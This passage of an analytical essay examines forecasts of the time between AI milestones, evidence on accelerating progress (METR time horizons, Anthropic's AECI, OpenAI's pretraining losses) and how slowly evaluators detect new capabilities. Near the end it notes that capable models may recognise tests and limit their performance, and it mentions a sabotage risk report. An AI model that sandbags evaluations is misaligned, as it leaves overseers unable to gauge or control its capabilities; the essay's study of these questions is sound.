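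Tadepalli also questions the productivity gains that staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he converts into a 1.3-fold gain. But OpenAI asked them to compare its latest AI with GPT-5.2, an earlier model that was already useful. Their answers therefore leave out GPT-5.2's contribution, and the total gain is probably larger. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, though its published results on research automation look much less dramatic than Anthropic's. This suggests to him that AI help does not yet decide which company leads.

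Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares estimates based on METR's measure with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times either company's figure.

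A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, milestones that depend on real work would come about 20 months later than the benchmark suggests. The gaps between them would stay the same because each would be equally late. Naam's evidence would support wider gaps only if the ratio keeps growing. He says it is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff may hand AI harder kinds of work as it improves.

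Some forecasters expect the milestones to come later but not further apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but he expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI. If he is right, the government would have more time to prepare before a SAR arrives, but hardly any more between a SAR and TED-AI.

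### The gaps side by side

| Forecast | First milestone | Last milestone | Median gap | Range | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | 3 years | 10% chance of under 3 months, 20% of over 10 years | Distance in effective compute |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 13 months | 3 months to over 73 years (80% interval) | Speed-up assigned to each milestone |
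| AI Futures Model with Lifland's adjustments, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% chance of under 1 year, 40% of over 3 years | How fast research taste improves |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI | Under 14 months for the most confident forecaster | At least a 35–65% chance of under 14 months | The 1.7-fold speed-up |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | AI as it was in November 2026 | Superintelligence | Over 1 year | One-in-three chance of under 1 year | A possible intelligence explosion |
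| Erdil, in debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, November 2026 | AI that beats any video game, 2027 | Full automation, 2040 | About 13 years | 10–20% chance of a software explosion within 3 years | Doubt that software alone can sustain acceleration |

The medians are not directly comparable because the milestones differ. Davidson's gap begins with AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work, while the gap in the November update begins only when AI has taken over AI research. Much of the difference between three years and 14 months could come from this choice of milestones.

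For a government, the chance that the gap is too short matters more than the median. Interpolating between the published probabilities on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance under Davidson's forecast that the gap is shorter than the 22 months the government needs. The chance is a little under half under Lifland's forecast from December 2025 and somewhat over half under the forecast from April 2025. The medians range from 13 months to three years, but under all three forecasts, a government that waits for the first milestone has a large chance of being too late.

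### Which gaps are calculations and which are guesses

Davidson's model calculates how fast effective compute grows, but he had to judge how far apart the milestones are. He called this distance one of the most important and uncertain inputs, second only to the total compute needed for AI that can do everything. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a tenfold increase in effective training compute might be enough to cover the distance. If AI must learn tasks that take months instead of seconds, the increase could exceed 100,000-fold. At the growth rate in his worked example, the smaller increase would take 2.1 years and the larger at least 10.5.

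Davidson's forecast also depends on his total requirement, for which his median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to about 10^31 raised the chance of a gap under one year from 25% to 40%, and the chance of one under three years from 50% to 70%. The government's chance of being too late then rises from about 40% to nearly 60%. Davidson's original estimate of three years is therefore unreliable for someone who thinks that powerful AI is close.

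Nearly all the inputs to the *AI 2027* forecast are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland supplied both the human research times and the speed-ups that the simulation combines. They used their four-year estimate for the first step to work out how quickly research gets harder, and from that derived the 19 and 95 years for the steps that follow, so an error in the first estimate carries over into the later ones. Halving all the speed-ups would have made the whole takeoff last about twice as long. They later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to do without it.

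The AI Futures Model uses more data. The forecasters estimated how quickly research taste improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills. But no one has measured research taste itself over many years, and the forecasters say the step from research ability to general ability is very rough. The gap between the SAR and TED-AI depends on that step, which Tadepalli disputes, so the model cannot do much to settle the disagreement.

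The forecast date of the first milestone depends heavily on the assumed shape of the METR trend. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions from December 2025, the automated coder was forecast for 2029 if time horizons grew superexponentially and 2034 if they grew exponentially. A faster exponential, doubling every four months, gave 2030. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, partly because people disagreed so strongly about the trend's shape (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how long the result takes to double. This avoids having to guess the shape of the METR trend, but it makes the forecast depend on measuring the speed-up accurately, which Tadepalli's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests is difficult.

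### How earlier versions have fared

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved five years later between the *AI 2027* model and its successor. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored some diminishing returns to research, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Less than a year later, METR's evidence suggested that early AI systems do help a great deal. The revision fixed real errors, but it may have left the model too pessimistic about how much AI speeds up its own development, the feedback loop that shortens the gaps between milestones.

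In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* again revised the dates, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. All three had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. His expected date for the SAR went from 2031 in December 2025 to around the end of 2028 in August 2026, and then to 2027 in November.

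In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027, so slower progress would widen the gaps between milestones as well as delay them. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to 75% in July, but by November they judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This combination is bad for warning time, because AI could reach the first milestone late and still pass the later ones in quick succession.

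Most other forecasters have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. These results are a reason to give less weight to forecasts that assume slow progress, but they cover how soon AI would reach particular levels, not the time between milestones. No one can yet score the gaps in the table, because AI has not reached the last milestone in any row.

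## Whether AI progress is superexponential now

AI progress is superexponential only if its doubling time keeps shrinking. AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, but that could also reflect a one-off jump, after which the old pace returns, or a lasting switch to a faster exponential, whose doubling time is shorter but constant. Commentators often confuse the three because each makes the recent part of a graph look steep.

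These changes affect the gaps between milestones very differently. The table gives the gaps in months for an index on which exponential growth is a straight line rising ten points a year, with a milestone every ten points. Each change happens just after AI passes a milestone. In the last row, the pace starts at ten points a year and goes up by another ten every year.

| What changes | 1st gap | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
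|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One-off jump of five points | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Pace doubles and stays there | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pace keeps rising | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

After one gap between milestones, nobody could tell the jump from the doubled pace, and the rising pace would look the least alarming of the three. By the fourth gap, the rising pace is the most alarming. Telling which kind of change occurred takes data from several later milestones, and the changes people now argue about are between nine months and two and a half years old.

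### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for all of these patterns. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | What it would mean |
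|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential growth at a constant pace |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models | A one-off jump, a faster exponential, or both |
| A straight line with at most one bend | A faster exponential |
| Straight line plus a logarithmic term, quadratic, power law, exponential | Superexponential growth that stays finite |
| Hyperbola | Superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date |

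The right-hand column is based on treating each index as a logarithm of capability. This is correct for the time horizon, because Epoch AI took its logarithm, but it is only a convention for the other three indices.

A flexible curve can always follow old data closely, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. They fitted each curve to the scores of the earliest models, compared its predictions with the scores of models from the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process.

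Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions across the three measures where it had. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. This pattern is a jump plus a faster exponential, with no sign that the pace kept rising afterwards.

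However, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two straight lines when Epoch AI tested the ranking by leaving out single models or short stretches of data. Epoch AI therefore says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The comparison also somewhat favored the two lines, because that fit takes into account which models are reasoning models, while the smooth curves are based only on dates.

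On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Its rules allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check the answers. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily on those tasks, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

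The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024, so either something else had sped up progress by April, or the data can date the change only to within several months.

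### The doubling time of the time horizon

In March 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. The table gives the doubling time in days. For models from before 2023, METR used the old estimates in both columns.

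| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Fits that start later give shorter doubling times. A pace that keeps rising would produce this pattern, but so would a single drop in the doubling time from seven months to three at the start of 2024, because a fit that starts in 2023 averages over the periods before and after the drop.

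The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the dates of milestones but not the gaps between them. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the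 long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and time horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that the faster trend would not last and that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of companies' computing, so they could increase it much faster than their total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

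The slowdown had not arrived by the spring of 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 5.3 hours. Anthropic reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. That is at least a threefold rise in four and a half months, or a doubling time of 85 days or less, which matches the trend since 2024. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to over 12, so one such comparison is not enough to tell whether doubling times are still shrinking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used.

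In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

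### AI 2027's curve

The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that time horizons would grow superexponentially, on the grounds that each doubling should be easier than the last. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, but a system that can complete a one-year project already has nearly all the skills it needs for a two-year project. And if AI eventually does tasks of every length at least as well as people do, its time horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

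If the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This growth is hyperbolic with a returns exponent of only about 1.15, so even a slight tendency for doublings to get easier makes the horizon infinite at a finite date.

The published curve used the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and it reached four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5 at 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. To catch up with the curve by the end of the year, the 80% length would have had to double about every six weeks, and it didn't. If the ratio between the two measures was the same for later models, Opus 4.5 reached about one hour at 80%, a quarter of the curve's figure. Mythos Preview reached three hours or more in April 2026, which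 is near the curve's figure for four months earlier.

The curve was too steep, which fits Lifland and Kokotajlo's finding that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. When the curve was criticized early on, its makers replied that it was a simplified version of their model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model itself. Progress could also follow a curve of the same shape, but later. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but its data covered only models released up to March 2025, a span that includes little of the faster period.

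The argument is more convincing about the time horizon than about AI in general. Ord warns that a time horizon could become infinite while other abilities lag. METR's November results give this some support, since the same models that complete very long programming tasks cannot yet design a useful evaluation.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The best evidence of a recent speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)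 summarises the work.

METR's public report centres on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

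The ratio of two straight lines' slopes can show that progress sped up, but not that it is still speeding up. A one-time jump can also raise the ratio without a lasting change of pace. Anthropic had calculated that, before Mythos Preview, its frontier rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. If progress had then continued at the old pace, the year's total gain would still have been about 1.4 times the usual amount. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend.

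Results from unreleased models make a one-time jump with no lasting speedup unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but points out that the internal models shared with METR since then lie on a steeper line. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On that reading, Anthropic's progress jumped and then followed a faster exponential, much like the change Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

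The pace may still be rising. Mowshowitz lists successive estimates of the speed-up: at least 1.5 in late September, then about 1.7, then METR's 1.9. But each new estimate included more data, and all three lie within METR's confidence interval, so they could describe the same steady pace.

METR's account of the causes is more suggestive. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI's contribution must then have grown since that time, and if the other factors did not fade, the total pace must have risen too. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because METR bases its estimates mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

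The speed-up is much smaller across the industry. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Public records don't show clearly whether the frontier as a whole has sped up again. The record scores that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026 rose at about 13 points a year over the first six steps and about 18 over the last six, which is also a ratio of 1.4. But nobody then broke the record for nearly three months, and counting that pause lowers the later pace to about 13. That figure slightly understates the later pace, because it includes the wait for the next record but not the gain. Still, the answer depends heavily on where the data stop.

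### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November OpenAI published a much more dramatic graph in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which discloses how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of e^−0.5, or about 61%. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code.

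*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in seven months as it did in the four years from 2022 to 2025. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

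The ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, show no break at that time, so a sevenfold change in this slope does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason for the difference. Models vary in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it, for example by working through a long chain of reasoning. Benchmark scores depend on both, while pretraining loss reflects only the first. OpenAI's models improved mainly through longer reasoning in some years and through better prediction in others, so their benchmark scores could rise steadily while the loss first stayed flat and then fell sharply.

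The note presents this as a hypothesis, but other evidence supports part of it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, though their capability scores were 127 and 149. A gain of 22 points takes about a year and a half at Epoch AI's usual trend. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that large-scale reinforcement learning there produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Loss is therefore a poor guide to the spacing of capability milestones. A planner who watched only loss would have missed the speed-up of 2024 and overestimated the one of 2026.

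Some of the sevenfold change may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch could have hidden some real improvement in 2024. That would make the earlier line too flat and the ratio too large, but it could not have caused a break in 2026.

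### Explanations that need no feedback loop

These speed-ups may have causes other than better AI researchers. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began that year, argued in November 2026 that Anthropic's acceleration repeats an earlier one at OpenAI. The frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI did, through reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic's public models show no change that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI were accelerating the whole field, the frontier's pace should have doubled twice, but it has not, and each company's pace has doubled only once.

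The argument has force because the speed-up of 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, shows that a company can double its pace without much help from AI. It would also explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when other developers are included, since Anthropic would partly be catching up with them. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's dividing line, so the explanation requires a long delay between the first reasoning model and training on a large enough scale.

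METR's view is compatible with a weaker version of the idea, in which the late arrival of reasoning training could be one of the other factors behind the acceleration in late 2025, and AI is responsible for most of the speed-up a year later. A late arrival should leave Anthropic at about twice its old pace until the benefits run out, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should push the pace higher.

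Giving researchers more chips for experiments, as Karthik Tadepalli suggests Anthropic did, would explain less of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli cites a 1.24-fold speed-up if experiment compute grows at twice its usual rate. That is about a quarter of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, or 60% of the smaller one it found across all developers. It is also slightly more than METR's estimate leaves for causes other than AI, which is 20% of the extra pace, or enough to make progress about 1.18 times as fast.

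In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes delayed gains as the explanation for OpenAI's losses. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved its problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements together and use computing power that it could not use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared almost exactly where the line bends, and gw estimates that the next large step came five or six months later, enough time for a training run of three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

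Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, fits this well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no backlog would show a smaller break. But if Anthropic's curve does have a break, a backlog at OpenAI can't explain it, so something else probably contributed. The two companies used different text, so the sizes of their breaks are not directly comparable.

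Together, gw and nostalgebraist describe two companies that each caught up in the area where the other had been ahead. OpenAI scaled up reasoning early and pretraining late, while Anthropic did the opposite. Catching up can make progress look superexponential for a year or so and then end, but it would still shorten the gaps between milestones during that time.

### An S-curve that the next models broke

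In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that progress might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Their curve is steepest at its midpoint, 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

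Later models quickly contradicted that curve. An S-curve's midpoint is at half its final height, and this curve's midpoint was in June 2025. METR's estimates for the models on either side of that date were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve must level off at about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out within a week of the last model in the data and reached 289 minutes on the old tasks. Five months later, Mythos Preview reached at least 960, nearly five times the ceiling. The small error was misleading because Ge and colleagues measured it on the same models they had used to fit the curve. They also measured it in minutes, so a few recent models counted far more than all the earlier ones.

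They also modeled capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. They estimated that the first curve reached its midpoint in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. OpenAI's pretraining losses are evidence against the first date, because they improved much faster in 2026 than before. The second date is harder to check because METR's older tasks could not measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, but Anthropic's AECI scores showed no sign of a slowdown through October.

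These failures do not refute the general idea. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves, each starting as the previous one levels off, can look like steady exponential growth until the final curve levels off. On this view, AI has kept up its pace because new techniques have always arrived in time, and growth would end if they stopped arriving. If they arrived faster and faster, for instance because AI was finding them, the same process would produce superexponential growth. Ge and colleagues did not set out to prove that AI has reached a plateau, and they say that data alone cannot rule out either outcome.

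### What no set of measurements can show

Ord's theory of growth laws implies that no finite stretch of data can show whether growth will diverge, because that depends on how fast AI improves at levels far beyond any existing system.

The data may not distinguish divergent growth from a plain exponential over the observable range. Suppose time horizons double every four months forever on one curve, while on another the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 2% less time than the one before. Only the second curve reaches infinity, after about 17 years, but after three years it is less than twice as high as the first. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it. Even with perfect measurements, growth could follow the second curve for those three years and then level off, much as world population left its hyperbola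 after three centuries.

This limits forecasts that the time horizon will become infinite, but planners don't need those forecasts. At the doubling time METR estimates for the period since 2024, milestones three doublings of the time horizon apart arrive about nine months apart. A government that takes 22 months to notice a milestone and respond is already too slow to do so before the next one arrives, even if progress never speeds up again.

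## How long it takes to notice that a milestone has been passed

The government in the running example spends four of its 22 months finding out that AI has passed a milestone. This takes time because AI usually passes a milestone inside a company, before the public can use the model. Someone then has to test the model, work out what the results mean and publish them. The detection lag is the total of these delays, with any overlap counted once.

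### From internal use to publication

The period in which only the company has the model has no fixed length and may never end. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a system like that were the first to pass a milestone, no product launch would alert outsiders. The company should find out much sooner, but it could also be slow to notice. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the missing filters in that headline, and a missing filter is arguably easier to spot than a new capability.

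Testing is comparatively quick. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs the model about 1,000 times on a set of tasks, six times per task. In theory this takes a day, but METR says the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people review the attempts in which the model may have cheated. Faster models would do little to speed up these fixes and reviews.

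Publishing a result can take longer than running the test. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and added the result to its public list on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later. Part of the delay was because METR publishes these estimates only for public models, and Anthropic did not announce this one until April. In August METR's list still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR said it lacked the capacity to cover every release.

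Checking a company's own claims tends to take longest. On 11 February, Anthropic issued a report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review of it 29 days later. Anthropic issued a broader risk report the same month, but METR did not publish its review of that one until May.

| What happened | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR runs its time-horizon tests on one model | – | – | at least 1 to 2 weeks |
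| METR tests Mythos Preview and publishes the result | March 2026 | 8 May | 5 to 10 weeks |
| METR reviews the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
| METR reviews the February risk report | February | 8 May | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Anthropic assesses its models and publishes the August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 30 days |
| METR investigates Anthropic's pace of progress and publishes | 12 August | 5 November | 85 days |

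A review that takes this long can be out of date when it appears. The February risk report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6. By the time the public could read METR's verdict on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already announced a much stronger model.

### Why tests give out as models improve

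METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. This works well if the model completes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. Once it completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to locate its limit, which is why METR warns about estimates above 16 hours.

METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. The scores of the best models therefore depend heavily on a few tasks whose lengths are only estimates.

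The table shows how this affects METR's estimates. The last column converts the width of each confidence interval into months of progress, using the 89-day doubling time METR found for models since 2024.

| Model | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 6 |
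| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 8 |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon figures for Opus 4.6 and says she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, even though METR could no longer measure AI progress with any precision.

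Suppose a government had chosen a time horizon of eight hours as its trigger. According to METR's central estimates, AI passed it with Opus 4.6, whose result METR published on 20 February. A government that wanted the whole confidence interval to lie above eight hours would have had to wait another 77 days, until METR published the Mythos Preview result on 8 May. Because the interval for Opus 4.5 extends to 12 hours, AI may already have passed the trigger in November 2025, more than five months before the Mythos Preview result.

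Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates, because different models' results are correlated and some of the error cancels out (METR, 2026). The published intervals are a little too narrow because they treat the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler finds that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. Counting the attempts in which people failed a task would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that means AI passed each level about 32 to 49 days earlier than METR's figures imply.

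METR responded to the ceiling by adding harder tasks in an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, 28 weeks after METR first attached the 16-hour warning to its public list. If time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they grew 4.6-fold in those 28 weeks, but the old tasks could not reliably measure any of that growth.

Harder tasks also take longer to test. Timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and open-ended work often needs human judges. For example, METR staff had to assess evaluations designed by models because no program could check whether they were useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Tests like these are more relevant than programming puzzles to whether AI can take over research, but they take more of the evaluators' time.

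Companies have the same problem with their own tests. By February, Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the results no longer showed what the models could not do. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

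METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It drew on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Such evidence takes months to accumulate and would not exist for a model that never leaves the company. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling too. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

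Models also increasingly identify tasks as possible tests, and METR (2026) warns that capable models may limit their performance, so even a well-designed evaluation could miss a milestone.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

In 2026 people publicly disputed whether AI had already passed a milestone that Anthropic had defined in advance. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing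 power or other inputs.

On 14 August Anthropic published its risk report on the models it had as of 15 July. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR later calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

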